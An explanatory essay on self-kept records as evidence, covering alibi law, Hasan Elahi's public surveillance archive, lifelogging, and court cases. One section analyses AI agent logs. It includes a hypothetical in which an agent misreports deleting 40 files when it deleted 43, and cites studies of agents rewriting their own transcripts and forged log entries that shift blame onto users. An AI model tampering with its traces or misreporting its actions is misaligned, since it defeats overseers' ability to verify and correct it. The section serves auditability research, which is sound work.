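# Self-kept records as evidence: Hasan Elahi's alibi archive, institutional logs, and AI agents that document their own actions

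## What makes a record an alibi, and who can control it?

A self-kept record is a record of an actor's conduct that the same actor makes and can select, edit or delete. Examples include a diary, a salesman's mileage book and a folder of phone photographs. Such records become evidence when somebody asks where the actor was or what the actor did. The artist Hasan Elahi deliberately built one, publishing a continuous record of his life after the FBI questioned him in 2002. AI agents, AI models that carry out tasks by running commands and using software tools, now also record their own work in written summaries, screenshots, videos and logs. People use these to check that the work went as it should, and sometimes to find out who or what caused damage.

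### The claim and its support

"Alibi" is Latin for "elsewhere". Merriam-Webster's *Alibi* entry defines the legal term as the defence of having been somewhere other than the scene of a crime when it happened. A man who tells the police that he was at his sister's house when someone smashed a shop window has given an alibi, even if nobody can confirm it.

The law of England and Wales distinguishes this claim from the evidence for it. Under the *Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996, Section 6A*, evidence supports an alibi if it tends to show that the accused was in a particular place or area at a particular time, and so was not, or was unlikely to have been, at the place of the alleged offence. Evidence can therefore support an alibi without proving it. An accused person who discloses an alibi must also give the name, address and date of birth of any witness who might support it,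 as far as the accused knows them. This gives investigators someone other than the accused to question.

True alibis often lack good support. Heath, Stein and Afiouni (2021), in *“But I Wasn’t There!” The Alibis of DNA Exonerees*, examined 377 people in the United States whom DNA evidence cleared after a wrongful conviction. Sixty-five percent had an alibi, but only about 10% presented physical evidence for it. Every alibi in this group failed, so the figures don't show how often alibis succeed in general. One of the exonerees, Dion Harrell, said he had been playing basketball with friends at the time of a rape. One of those friends, a police detective, testified at the trial, but the jury convicted Harrell and he spent four years in prison. In the ranking that Heath and colleagues use, an alibi is stronger when its witnesses have less motive to lie and its physical evidence is harder to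 fabricate. A record that the accused made alone comes from someone with a motive to lie, and it is often easy to fabricate.

An AI agent has no location in the ordinary sense and may be running on several computers at once. For software, "alibi" is therefore more useful in a slightly wider sense, as a claim, with or without support, that the agent was elsewhere or doing something else at the time of the act.

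The US Department of Justice's *Legal Terms Glossary* defines exculpatory evidence as evidence that tends to show innocence. The opposite is inculpatory, or incriminating, evidence. If a burglary takes place in Leeds at nine in the evening, a toll receipt stamped with that hour at a bridge two hundred miles away is exculpatory for the driver, while a parking ticket from the burgled street is incriminating. Whether a record is exculpatory or incriminating depends on the accusation. The same toll receipt would incriminate the driver if the charge were breaking a nine o'clock curfew. Someone who edits a record after hearing the accusation can therefore tell which entries will help, which is hard for someone who keeps the record without knowing what the accusation will be.

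### Who does the recording

Lifelogging is the continuous recording of one's own life with cameras, sensors or software. For example, a woman might clip a small camera to her coat each morning and let it take a picture every twenty seconds. In *A Privacy by Design Approach to Lifelogging*, Gurrin, Albatal and colleagues stress that the capture is usually passive, meaning that the devices run without the wearer starting anything, and report that a wearable camera can take up to 4,000 pictures in a day. The wearer may not even know everything in the archive, whereas a diarist chooses every line. But the wearer still decides when to put the camera on, and the archive that Gurrin and colleagues have in mind is private, for the wearer's own use.

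Sousveillance is recording by a person under observation, such as a motorist who films the police officer writing the ticket, whereas surveillance is recording by an authority. The engineer Steve Mann, who had been wearing computers and cameras for decades, coined the word from the French for "from below" and "to watch". *Sousveillance* (Mann, 2004) defines it both as the recording of people in authority by people beneath them, such as shoppers photographing shopkeepers, and as the recording of any activity by somebody taking part in it. The second sense covers most lifelogging. Mann also wrote that authorities control surveillance, while individuals can control sousveillance.

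An institutional log is a record of people's or machines' conduct that an organisation makes and holds, usually automatically and for its own purposes. Whether a record is self-kept depends on whose conduct is in question. For example, when an employee taps a badge on an office door, the building's computer stores the name and the time. The employee did not write the entry and cannot edit it, so it is fairly independent evidence of when the employee came in. It is much less independent in a dispute over whether the employer's door system worked that day, because the employer keeps the log and is also the party under suspicion.

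### Five questions to ask of any record

Labels such as "log" or "diary" don't settle how much control the interested party has. These five questions do most of that work.

1. Who writes it?
2. Who chooses what it captures?
3. Does the writing happen at the time of the events or afterwards?
4. Who holds it?
5. Who can change it?

Custody of a record consists of both holding it and being able to change it. A person can have one without the other. For example, an employee may carry a sealed envelope without being able to alter the letter inside, and a technician may be able to edit a database stored in another country.

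| | Diary | Bank statement | Aircraft flight recorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it? | The diarist | The bank's computers | Sensors and microphones on the aircraft |
| Who chooses what it captures? | The diarist | The bank | Regulators and manufacturers, before the flight |
| At the time or afterwards? | Afterwards, often the same evening | At or soon after each payment | At the time, continuously |
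| Who holds it? | The diarist | The bank, with a copy for the customer | The airline, until investigators take it |
| Who can change it? | The diarist | The bank; the customer can alter only the copy | Hardly anyone, though a crew may be able to cut its power |

One person has complete control of the diary. If that person is the suspect, a reader can't tell a missing page from a day on which nothing happened.

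The bank statement is much harder for a customer to falsify, so long as the investigator gets it from the bank. A printout from the customer is weaker evidence, even with the same contents, because the customer could have altered it. Even the bank's copy records very little. It can show that a card was used to buy petrol in Leeds at ten past three, but not who used it.

A flight recorder gives pilots, the people whose conduct is in question, almost no control over the record. Perhaps for that reason, people who record themselves like to compare their systems to one. Gurrin and colleagues liken a lifelog to a black box, and Mann did the same for his wearable equipment, which generally sent its data to remote locations to protect it from accidental or malicious damage. Remote storage helps if a security guard smashes the camera, but by itself it doesn't stop a wearer who has the password to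 the remote computer from deleting an awkward hour. The wearer can also take the camera off.

### What an AI agent leaves behind

The model inside an AI agent is usually a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. It can't delete a file or send an email on its own. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, describes an agent as a model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. The harness is the ordinary software that makes the loop work. Willison explains in *How coding agents work* that the harness gives the model a list of the available tools, and the model writes a request to use one in an agreed format. The harness carries out the request and returns the result as text, which the model reads before writing its next request. The loop repeats until the task is finished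 or the harness hits a limit.

The model keeps no memory between turns. Willison points out that the harness has to store the conversation and replay all of it each time. So when a user asks an agent what it did earlier, the model answers from the replayed conversation, like someone answering questions about a meeting by reading the minutes.

Suppose a user asks an agent to delete every file more than two years old from a folder. The model requests a list of the folder's contents, and the harness returns one with 40 files that old. The model then writes a deletion command that is slightly too broad, and the harness runs it, deleting 43 files, three of them less than two years old. Many deletion commands print nothing when they succeed, so the model gets back a blank result and reports that the job is done. A week later, the user asks what the agent deleted.

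One of the three kinds of record here is the agent's account, which is what the agent itself writes about its actions. In this case, it might write a week after the event that it deleted 40 files, all more than two years old. That statement is false, but the agent need not have been dishonest, because the number 40 follows from the list in the replayed conversation and the number 43 appears nowhere in that conversation.

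An artifact is an item that the agent produces to show its work. Some agent products supply artifacts routinely. In this case the agent might attach a screenshot of the Reports folder with no old files left in it. The screenshot is genuine, but the agent chose which folder to show and when, and a user who has forgotten the three missing files won't learn about them from a picture of what remains.

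The trace is the record that the harness or another system captures automatically. It includes the request for the list, the list, the exact deletion command, the blank result, and the time of each. The trace is the best of the three records here because a careful reader could see from the command that it was too broad. But the trace is also incomplete, because it does not list what the command removed.

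The trace usually contains the account as well. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by the AI company Anthropic, uses "trace" as another word for "transcript" and includes in it the model's outputs and reasoning, its tool calls and their results. So the trace of the deletion job would include the sentence about 40 files. It would be good evidence that the model wrote the sentence but no evidence that the sentence is true. Anthropic distinguishes the trace from the outcome, which is the final state of the world outside the conversation. In its example, a booking agent tells the customer the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. For the deleted files, the outcome is the state of the disk, and comparing the disk with a backup would show which files are gone.

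*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes a principle of auditability, under which authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify what an agent did, both during and after the task. It advises developers to log inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning. The trace in the example falls short of that standard because it lacks the outcome. Even a complete log can still be edited after the harness writes it. The document separately makes the organisations that deploy agents responsible for protecting the log and making tampering detectable.

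### When the trace is also self-kept

Automatic capture determines who writes the trace and when, but custody depends on where the harness stores the file. If the file is on the same computer, in a folder the agent can write to, the agent that deleted 43 reports can also remove the deletion command from the trace. It might even delete the trace during a larger clean-up, without meaning to hide anything.

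This arrangement is common. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the agents it examined, which run on users' own machines, keep a simple log file that malicious add-ons or tools can overwrite. Ordinary operating systems protect their logs better, for instance with a setting that lets programs add lines to a file but not alter earlier ones. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) also compares agents with operating systems. In an operating system, the audit trail comes from the kernel, the core that ordinary programs can't override, whereas the agent being audited writes its own transcript to files that its tools can modify. In tests of three command-line agents, two rewrote their transcripts in "bypass" mode. When resuming a session, all three loaded a forged entry as if the user had written it.

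In the deletion example, a forged entry in the trace could also change the agent's later account, because the harness replays the stored conversation to the model. A user who checks that account against the trace will find that they match, but this isn't evidence that the account is true, because both come from the same altered file. Worse, a forged entry could make it look as if the user gave permission. If one added line seemed to show the user asking for the three current files to be deleted as well, the user would appear responsible instead of the agent.

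An agent with write access to its traces hasn't necessarily changed them, and most traces are presumably just what the harness recorded. But an altered trace may look the same as an unaltered one. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) illustrates this with an agent whose log lists three emails, while an independent gateway that the messages pass through recorded four. Without the gateway's record, someone who reads only the log can't distinguish an agent that sent three emails and logged them all from one that sent four and left one out. According to the paper, an agent's log has no such independent counterpart by default.

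*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) concludes that an audit which rests on self-reported logs is "a narrative, not evidence". If that is right, the same objection seems to apply to the diary and to Elahi's photographs. Yet people do rely on self-kept records, sometimes with good reason. What can a record prove when the party it would clear controls it?

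## What did Hasan Elahi's records prove, and to whom?

Hasan Elahi kept two records that retellings of his story often treat as one. The first was an ordinary appointments calendar, written before he knew that anyone suspected him, which he read out to an investigator at Detroit airport in June 2002. The second was *Tracking Transience*, a website where he published photographs, map positions and bank data from his daily life. He built the website after the FBI had finished questioning him, so it can't have helped to clear him.

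Some accounts reverse that order, which Elahi's own chronology rules out. *Self Surveillance* (2007), a post on the self-tracking website Quantified Self, describes Elahi trying to prove his innocence by flooding the agencies with phone records, expenses and pictures of every meal until they pressed him to stop.

### The tip and the calendar

Elahi (2011) gives the fullest account in *You Want to Track Me?*, an article for the *New York Times*. He had been teaching in Tampa, Florida, and rented a storage unit near the university. Somebody reported that he had explosives and had fled on 12 September 2001, the day after the 9/11 attacks. According to *Enemy of the State*, a profile in *GOOD* magazine, the unit's owners made the report, which was about "an Arab man". Elahi, a Bangladeshi-born US citizen, told the magazine that he wasn't an Arab and that the owners had never seen inside the unit.

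On 19 June 2002 Elahi landed at Detroit on his way home from an exhibition abroad. Immigration officers took him aside, and a man in a dark suit questioned him for half an hour about his trip before asking where he had been on 12 September. Elahi read out that day's entries from his Palm, a pocket electronic organiser. He had to pay his storage rent at 10, meet Judith at 10:30, and teach an introductory class from 12 to 3 and an advanced one from 3 to 6. The two men went through about six months of appointments. When the man asked what was in his storage unit, Elahi said it held winter clothes, spare furniture and junk, but no explosives.

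GOOD reports that the FBI asked about 11 September rather than 12 September. Both dates may be right, because Elahi recalled in his July 2011 talk *FBI, here I am!* that the agent went through a series of dates, including the 11th.

A calendar is a list of plans. In the newspaper article, Elahi's entries read like a to-do list, with items such as "pay storage rent at 10". In the talk, he put them in the past tense, saying that he paid the bill, met Judith and taught the classes. He probably did, but the calendar couldn't establish that any of it happened, and many Americans' plans fell through on 12 September 2001.

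The calendar on Elahi's Palm was still fairly good evidence, mainly because of when he wrote it. He could have edited it at any time, but he apparently didn't know that 12 September mattered until the agent asked. The storage entry also makes the calendar more believable, because it connected him with the storage business on the day he supposedly fled, and somebody doctoring the calendar would probably have removed it. But the entry doesn't show that he was innocent, since a man who had left explosives in a unit would want the rent paid so that nobody opened it.

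The entries also gave investigators other people to ask. They could ask Judith, who was one of his graduate students, the students in two classes, who would know whether he had turned up to teach, and the storage company, which would have its own record of any payment. English law requires a defendant who discloses an alibi to provide leads of this kind. *Spoofing Big Brother* (2007), an article in *Policy Innovations*, an online magazine of the Carnegie Council, reports that the FBI investigated Elahi's family, friends and employer, so agents may well have checked the classes, though neither that article nor Elahi's describes them doing so.

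Even if every appointment had checked out, the calendar could have helped to rebut only half of the accusation, that Elahi had fled. Someone had to look inside the storage unit to find out what was there, and Elahi's article doesn't mention a search.

### What cleared him?

The agent in Detroit told Elahi that he had enough information and would pass it to the Tampa office, which had started the inquiry. A few weeks later a Justice Department official called him in. For the next six months he went repeatedly to the federal building in Tampa, where interviewers asked him, among other things, whether he had ever met anyone from Al Qaeda, Hamas or Hezbollah.

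The questioning ended with polygraph tests. A polygraph, or lie detector, records bodily reactions such as pulse and sweating while a person answers questions, and its reliability is disputed. Elahi usually says he took nine tests in a row, as he did in CBS News' *The Perfect Alibi*, while GOOD mentions a single three-hour test. Nine short rounds in one sitting would fit both accounts, though neither describes that. PRI (2013), a radio network, reported that the tests proved he spoke no Arabic and didn't know how to make explosives, but a polygraph can't prove either claim.

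An agent then told Elahi that the FBI had cleared him. He travelled a lot and worried that an officer at another airport wouldn't have heard, so he asked for a letter, but the FBI wouldn't give him one. On the radio programme On the Media, he explained that the FBI couldn't formally clear someone it had never formally charged. Policy Innovations gives a different reason, that a letter would have confirmed that the interrogations took place. The clearance was therefore spoken, and the public evidence for it is Elahi's word.

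It is also unclear whether Elahi was on the government's terrorist watch list. Policy Innovations stated as fact that he was still on it in 2007. Boing Boing's *Man who claims FBI is after him puts entire life online* (2007), which reprints part of a *Wired* feature by Clive Thompson, presents the listing as Elahi's claim. PRI reported in 2013 that his name had "yet to be fully cleared". Elahi's own article doesn't mention a watch list. The US government generally won't tell people whether they are on one, so he may not have known for certain.

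Journalists have tended to credit Elahi's records for his clearance. GOOD called the Palm his salvation, PRI wrote that his detailed accounting of his whereabouts helped him walk free, and the host of On the Media credited the "wealth of personal information at his fingertips". Elahi's own explanations vary. In his exhibition statement, *Thousand Little Brothers*, he credits the interviews and polygraph tests. In the *New York Times*, he wrote that the Detroit agent seemed to start doubting the tip because Elahi had been cooperative and had meticulous records. *Keep an eye on Hasan Elahi*, Zuckerman's (2006) write-up of a conference talk, reports that Elahi believed only a common culture saved him. He could quote country songs and talk about college football, which he thought a terrorist would find hard to fake.

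The timing suggests that the calendar played a modest role, since the FBI would hardly have needed six months of interviews if it had settled the matter in June. The calendar does seem to have got Elahi out of the airport. The Jambar, a student newspaper, reports that he showed the agent his schedule, convinced the officials that he was no danger and caught his connecting flight to Florida. After that, the entries may have given agents facts to check, or the polygraphs may have mattered more. Elahi was also guessing when he wrote that he "must have" completed the polygraphs to the agents' satisfaction.

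### How the website worked

After the clearance, Elahi began telephoning the FBI before each trip. He later switched to emails, which grew longer and came to include photographs and links. *Watching Me Watching You* (Zuckerman, 2014) reports that the reply was always "Thank you. Be safe." In 2003 Elahi wrote software that turned his mobile phone into a tracking device, and he started making the results public.

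Elahi had more control over the photographs than over the tracking. A GPS receiver reported his position, and the site displayed it as a red arrow on a map. When he was out of range the arrow didn't move, so during a twelve-hour flight it pointed to the airport he had left. For the photographs, he chose what to photograph, took the picture and sent it, and his server sorted it into a category, such as airline meals, airports, hotel beds, toilets, parking lots off Interstate 80 or tacos eaten in Mexico City. He also listed every flight he had taken since birth and posted data from his bank account, including a 34-cent foreign transaction fee.

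The site held more than 20,000 images in May 2007, after about three years of posting, 46,000 in 2011 and, by Zuckerman's count, 70,000 in November 2014. Elahi's average therefore stayed between 17 and 20 pictures a day, or roughly one for every waking hour. This is far fewer than the hundred or so that *Wired* expected him to post on the day of its interview. At the average rate, he would have had enough time between pictures to drive to a storage unit and fill it.

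The pictures show places and seldom show Elahi himself. He said in the 2011 talk that he shot them so anonymously that "it could be anyone". One shows an empty hallway in Salt Lake City. Elahi told the audience that he could say exactly whom he was with there, but a viewer would have to take his word for it. Used this way, the photograph, like the calendar, helps him give a detailed account of himself.

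Elahi relied on his bank to make up for this. If he posted a picture of a shop, his bank records might show a purchase there, such as $14.79 of fuel at a Safeway in Vallejo, California, on 9 May. He called the bank an independent third party that verified his presence. But visitors saw only the copy he chose to post, which is weaker evidence than the bank's own record. The FBI could ask the bank for the original, in which case Elahi's copy was useful mainly for showing agents where to look. Ordinary visitors had to trust him because they couldn't ask the bank.

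### Checking a flight

GOOD describes how a visitor might use the site to check whether Elahi flew from Tokyo to Newark on a given date. The visitor starts with his pictures of the Tokyo airport, including one of the urinal he used. They suggest that his camera was there at the time shown, though the time comes from Elahi's own phone and server. If the day's bank records include a meal bought at the airport, somebody probably had his card there. The visitor can also look up the flight to confirm that it existed and when it left, but not who was on board. The catalogue of airline meals should include a tray from that flight, and the arrow on the map should stay at Tokyo for half a day before it jumps to Newark.

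A liar would have to make all of these details agree, but a friend could produce every one of them by taking the flight with Elahi's phone and bank card. The airline's passenger list and the passport check at Newark would expose the friend, but a visitor to the website can't see those records. The FBI could get both without Elahi's help, so for an international flight the website adds little to what the government can already find out.

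Elahi's archive adds more where institutions have a gap in their records. Zuckerman's 2006 write-up describes Elahi flying to Singapore and staying in the airport for four days without going through customs, photographing every noodle dish and every toilet. The airlines would have records of his arrival and departure, but Singapore's border officers would have no record of him entering the country. His pictures and card payments may be the best evidence of where he was for much of those four days, though the pictures would have been the easiest to fake.

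### Would forging it take a team?

Zuckerman's write-up includes an argument for believing the archive anyway. Anyone can alter a photograph, but altering as many as Elahi puts online "would require a whole team". That was surely true of the archive as a whole in 2006, before software could generate convincing photographs on request. Faking a year of his life would have taken thousands of pictures consistent with each other, down to the plates in his kitchen, and with bank and airline records of which city he was in.

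But a false alibi only has to cover an afternoon, not a year, and at Elahi's usual rate that takes about five pictures. He could have taken them the day before or lent a friend the phone. He wrote the phone's software and controlled the website, so he could presumably have given them any times he liked. Leaving something out would have been even easier and required no forgery. The many genuine pictures would make the lie more believable, because a visitor who had checked twenty and found nothing wrong would have little reason to doubt the next.

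A better reason to believe the archive is that Elahi posted it as he went along, without knowing which hour anyone would ask about. If someone falsely accused him of a crime on an ordinary Tuesday, his pictures from that day would carry some weight, for the same reason that the calendar did. They would carry much less weight if he had planned the crime, because he would have known which hour he needed an alibi for.

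Elahi has claimed more than this. He told CBS News that if anyone accused him of terrorism, he could prove them wrong. No record of a person's whereabouts can do that, because someone can support terrorism from anywhere. The FBI in Tampa also asked whom he had met, and his photographs mostly don't show people.

His phone records might have been more relevant, but accounts conflict on whether he published them. Zuckerman wrote in 2006 that Elahi kept them offline to protect the privacy of the people he talked to. A later text from the Artefact Festival lists communication records among the available material, and Elahi's 2011 article mentions screenshots of them. He may have changed his mind. If he did withhold them in the early years, he had a decent reason, but an investigator would still have lacked the records that showed his contacts.

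### Flooding the market

Elahi also wanted the archive to protect his privacy. "It's economics," he told *Wired*. "I flood the market" (quoted in Slashdot, *FBI Target Puts His Life Online*, 2007). He reasons that intelligence agencies trade in information, which has value only while access to it is restricted. By his logic, if he gives everything to everybody, the FBI's file on him becomes worthless.

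When On the Media asked Elahi whether publishing his records worked by scarcity or by sheer volume, he said it was a bit of both. The scarcity argument, that information loses value once it is public, fits the FBI poorly. Investigators usually want to know whether a fact is true, not to sell it, and a receipt that puts a suspect at the scene is just as incriminating on a website. Publicity might weaken officials who rely on knowing things about a person that others don't, but Elahi could publish only what he had. His photographs could not have devalued the false tip that caused all the trouble in 2002, because it was in a government file and he learned of it only when an agent asked him about explosives.

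The argument that Elahi posted too many pictures for anyone to look through is better, but it holds only for somebody browsing the site. An agency can copy the site, sort the pictures by date and look at the twenty or so from the day it cares about. Elahi made the argument by comparing his site to Facebook, where people will look through a friend's four photographs but not through 500. Zuckerman suggested in 2014 that there was too much imagery for any human, including Elahi's FBI agent, to process.

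At least one outsider analysed Elahi's data. In *Selfies, Sousveillance & Participatory Countersurveillance* (Elahi and Rüst, 2015), a public conversation between two artists at a Los Angeles museum, Elahi said that the physicist Albert-László Barabási had asked for the data and sent back a probability map. Barabási was trying to show that Elahi's movements were completely unpredictable. By Elahi's account, Barabási added that someone so far from the norm fitted no profile, so perhaps the FBI had been on to something. The noise in the data hadn't prevented the analysis, and the result might interest an investigator.

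Elahi concedes that one person flooding the intelligence agencies with data is "purely symbolic", but argues that if 300 million Americans did the same, the intelligence system would need rebuilding from the ground up. Something like this has since happened. *How Not to Be Seen* (Moser, 2021) reports that 3.2 billion images are shared online every day, about half of what 300 million people would produce at Elahi's rate. This probably hasn't hurt the agencies. A member of the Los Angeles audience recalled the security expert Bruce Schneier's remark that the National Security Agency had noticed corporations already watching everybody and wanted a share of the data. If Schneier is right, people who publish their lives are helping the agencies gather data more than overwhelming them.

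It is uncertain how closely the FBI followed the site. Elahi wrote in 2011 that he trusted the bureau had seen all 46,000 images. His evidence of official interest is his server logs, in which he found repeat visits from the Department of Homeland Security, the CIA and the Executive Office of the President. The lists of visitors he has given in talks and interviews don't name the FBI, although one includes its parent department, the Department of Justice. Such a log entry shows that a computer on an agency's network requested a page, but not who was using the computer or why. Elahi acknowledged that it might be someone curious about a "wacky project". The logs are also self-kept, and he told the audience of his 2011 talk that he had cleaned up the list a little so they could read it.

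### An alibi that is hard to use

Elahi made the site "deliberately user-unfriendly", although a suspect normally wants the evidence for an alibi found quickly. He told On the Media that he wanted visitors to play the FBI agent, cross-referencing one database with another, and to realise that "this could be me". He also wanted to hide. Zuckerman quotes him calling the work "camouflage through overexposure", and in Los Angeles he compared it to the pixelated pattern on army uniforms.

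In the same conversation, Elahi called the work "pure evidence" and said it involved no editorialising. The moderator, Peggy Weil, remarked that he made a lot of decisions for someone whose images were unedited. "They are edited," he replied. When Rüst asked whether he edited himself, he said yes and no.

Elahi's archive can both hide him and prove where he was, as long as he is there to guide the search. He knows his way around it, so he could show an agent the right photo of a bed and the right receipt, while strangers would get lost. But then the suspect is choosing the evidence. An agent who wanted to look for a missing evening would have to work against the site's design. An agency with programmers could do that, so the awkward interface probably hid Elahi best from ordinary visitors, who had never been a threat to him.

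Scholars of surveillance art have often been more interested in how Elahi hides than in his alibi. On one reading, his absence from the photographs is their point, because he becomes anonymous by appearing to disclose everything. Elahi likes an interpretation by Joshua Takano Chambers-Letson, who treats the project as a performance of the law for the law, with Elahi playing the part of legal evidence. Simon Hogue, who dates the work from 2003 to 2020, insists instead on "the impossibility of evasion". He argues that surveillance leaves people vulnerable, and that by making himself visible Elahi claimed a right to exist and gave the public a way to resist together. Hogue's view fits the practical evidence better, because although Elahi kept much of his life out of the pictures, nothing suggests that publishing them reduced what the government knew about him.

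In 2006 Elahi regarded the site as his "perpetual alibi" for the next time the FBI questioned him. None of these accounts describes any later questioning, so it seems that no investigator tested the alibi. The website may have kept the agents away, or they may have had no further reason to come.

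## Do personal records protect the people who keep them?

No investigator seems to have tested Elahi's archive, but police and prosecutors have tested other people's records. Some records cleared the people who made them and others implicated them, depending largely on who held the data.

### The case for recording yourself

Steve Mann, who coined "sousveillance", made his early wearable cameras as seeing aids, and they didn't necessarily record anything. By his account, security guards later pushed him out of the Art Gallery of Ontario, and the chief curator afterward gave possible copyright infringement as the reason. After incidents like this, Mann added a "retroactive record" function to every seeing aid his laboratory made, so that the wearer would have an evidence log if it happened again.

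He starts with a shop that films its customers to have evidence if it accuses somebody of stealing. A customer has just as good a reason to film, whether to rebut that accusation or to show that the shop has chained its fire exits shut. Gans and Mann (2015), in *Our surveillance society needs a dose of integrity to be reliable*, add that a shop with the only recording can choose not to keep it. So a guard who makes a customer switch off a camera is removing evidence that a court might need, and the court will have to spend more to find out what happened.

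Their remedy is a "Veillance Contract", under which a party that forbids other people to record, or destroys their recordings, would lose the right to use its own recordings as evidence. Bollier, a writer who has followed Mann's work, compares this to contract law, where a court might reject a contract that only one side can produce. Mann (2009) also wanted people who order a device off to be liable for the consequences. When the organiser of a condominium meeting banned his computerised glasses, Mann asked whether the organiser would accept liability if he tripped without them.

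Mann is right about custody, because two recordings held by opposing parties are much harder to falsify than one. The penalty is harder to defend. In Bollier's version, the shop's footage would be inadmissible in any later proceeding. If a shop with a no-cameras sign filmed one customer stabbing another, the victim would lose that evidence because of the shop's rule. Gans and Mann's narrower wording stops only the shop from using the footage, but a thief might still go free because the shop had banned cameras. Their other suggestion avoids this problem by having shops and police forces stream their video to a trusted third party as they record it, which would make it harder to falsify the footage or deny that it existed.

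Gordon Bell, a Microsoft researcher who wore a camera that took a picture about every 20 seconds, went further than Mann. He and Jim Gemmell predicted in their book *Total Recall* that courts would come to regard testimony as less reliable if no device data backed it up. The lawyer Stephen Wu discusses this prediction in RSA Conference's *Lifelogging Devices May Revolutionize Court Testimony*. He expects lawyers to ask every witness about such devices and points out that a recording can contradict the wearer as easily as support him. Once a lawsuit looks likely, the wearer may also have a duty to preserve the log, so someone who started one for protection may no longer be free to delete it if it becomes embarrassing.

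Even an honest person's log can mislead. In a comment on *Life Recorder* (Schneier, 2010), a blog post about wearable recorders, a man described carrying a voice recorder in the months before his divorce. He wrote that his wife had threatened to bruise herself and accuse him of violence. He deleted most days' recordings but kept those from days when she threatened him or did something "crazy". He believed the recorder protected him, partly because he told her about it. But a stranger who listened to the files he kept would hear only her worst days and could not know what he had said on the others.

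### Three accusations

In October 2009, New York police arrested 19-year-old Rodney Bradford for a robbery in Brooklyn. Around the time of the robbery, somebody had posted a status update to his Facebook page from a computer in his father's apartment, miles away in Harlem. Prosecutors subpoenaed Facebook to check where the update had come from, and then dropped the charge.

Bradford apparently wrote the update, but Facebook held the data about when and where it was posted, so he couldn't have altered that data after his arrest. As with Elahi's bank card, though, somebody else could have been using the account. A robber who planned ahead could have given a friend his password. The prosecutors evidently found that unlikely, and for a short, casual post it probably was.

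Zachary McCoy came to the attention of the police because of his own location data. He rode his bicycle in loops around his neighbourhood in Gainesville, Florida, and tracked the rides with an app that used Google's location services. One ride in March 2019 took him near the site of a burglary. The following January, Google emailed him that it was about to release his data to the police. The Markup's *What Are Geofence Warrants?* (2020) explains that the police had obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over anonymised data on the devices inside a chosen area at a chosen time. The police can then ask for more information about any device that interests them. They had no camera footage, eyewitness or forensic evidence against McCoy.

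The Markup doesn't report that the same data later cleared McCoy. He hired a lawyer, who fought the warrant before Google released his personal information, and the police didn't pursue the case. His ride history could certainly have helped, since several months of the same loop would suggest that he was passing the scene on his usual route. Google held any such history, but the police had asked only about one place during one hour, and data that narrow can make a passing cyclist look like a suspect.

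Prosecutors used GPS data from Mark Fellows's own running watch against him at his murder trial. Police had found the Garmin watch at his home, and its log included a trip to the area around Paul Massey's house about three months before Massey was shot in Salford in 2015. The prosecution presented the trip as reconnaissance. In January 2019 a jury in Liverpool convicted Fellows of two murders, including Massey's, and he received a whole-life sentence.

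Fellows could have wiped the watch or thrown it away, but he may have forgotten what was on it. His control over it made the evidence against him more believable, because he had no reason to forge a log that placed him near his victim's house. If the log had shown him in another city on the day of the shooting, the jury would have had good reason to ask whether he was the one wearing the watch.

Three cases that made the news can't show how often records help, but they suggest that innocent people benefit most from data that someone else holds, as Bradford did. They also have the least control over who else sees that data. According to The Markup, Google reported that geofence requests rose by 1,500% between 2017 and 2018 and by at least another 500% the following year.

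### What happens to people without records?

Bradford's update stood out because few suspects had anything like it. If most people could produce a log, a suspect who couldn't would look worse than he does today. In the law review article *Unraveling Privacy*, Peppet (2011) explains how this can happen without anyone forcing people to disclose anything.

In one of Peppet's examples, the car insurer Progressive offered drivers up to 25% off their premiums if they let a monitor in the car track how they drove. Careful drivers have an obvious reason to accept, but once enough of them do, the insurer may assume that anyone who refuses is a bad driver.

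Economists usually explain the logic with crates of oranges. A crate holds at most 100 oranges, and the seller knows how many are inside. The buyer can't open the crate before it ships but can count the oranges on arrival, and there are stiff penalties for lying. A seller with 100 oranges will say so, because a buyer who hears nothing will assume there are fewer. Buyers can then infer that a silent seller has at most 99, so a seller with 99 will say so too, and so on down to the seller with one. Robert Frank called this the full disclosure principle, and other economists call the process unraveling.

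Alibis can unravel in the same way. Suppose cash disappears from an office one evening and the manager asks five employees where they were. Each has a phone log that accounts for part of the evening: 100% for Anna, 80% for Bill, 60% for Carol, 40% for Dave and 20% for Ed. The manager knows the five percentages but not whose is whose. Anyone who shows a log gets a trust score equal to the percentage it covers, and anyone who stays silent gets the average percentage for the silent group.

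| Round | Still silent | Score for silence | Who gains by showing a log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All five | 60 | Anna and Bill |
| 2 | Carol, Dave, Ed | 40 | Carol |
| 3 | Dave, Ed | 30 | Dave |
| 4 | Ed | 20 | Nobody |

The manager never ordered anyone to show a log, but Ed scores 20 whether he shows his or not. In the first round, he would have scored 60 by keeping it private. Anna's disclosure was voluntary and harmless to her, but it lowered the score of everyone who hadn't disclosed.

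The alibi case is worse than the orange case in one respect. The seller discloses the number of oranges, which is what the buyer cares about, but the logs show the manager only who has a good log, not who took the cash. Ed's phone may have run out of battery, and a sixth employee who didn't own a phone would score zero however honest she was.

Peppet describes conditions that can stop unraveling before everyone has disclosed, including the cost of disclosure. Suppose that getting a phone company to certify a log is worth the trouble only for a gain of more than 25 points. Anna still gains 40 by disclosing, which lowers the score for silence to 50. Bill then gains 30 by disclosing, which lowers it to 40. Carol would gain only 20, so the process stops with three people silent. But Peppet expects such costs to keep falling as monitoring gets cheaper.

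An employee's silence is weaker evidence against her if the manager can't tell whether she is hiding a log or never had one. This gives some protection to the employee without a phone, although she can't prove that she has no log. The protection will shrink as keeping a log becomes normal.

Sometimes the audience doesn't assume the worst when information is withheld. Before a US law required nutrition labels, makers of low-fat salad dressing labelled their bottles, while makers of fattier dressing didn't. Peppet cites a study by Alan Mathios, who reasoned that shoppers couldn't tell how bad an unlabelled dressing was because there is no obvious upper limit on fat. Makers of moderately fatty dressings could therefore leave off labels, as makers of very fatty ones did. An alibi for an evening has a clear worst case, which is no evidence at all, so Ed probably couldn't benefit from the same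 uncertainty.

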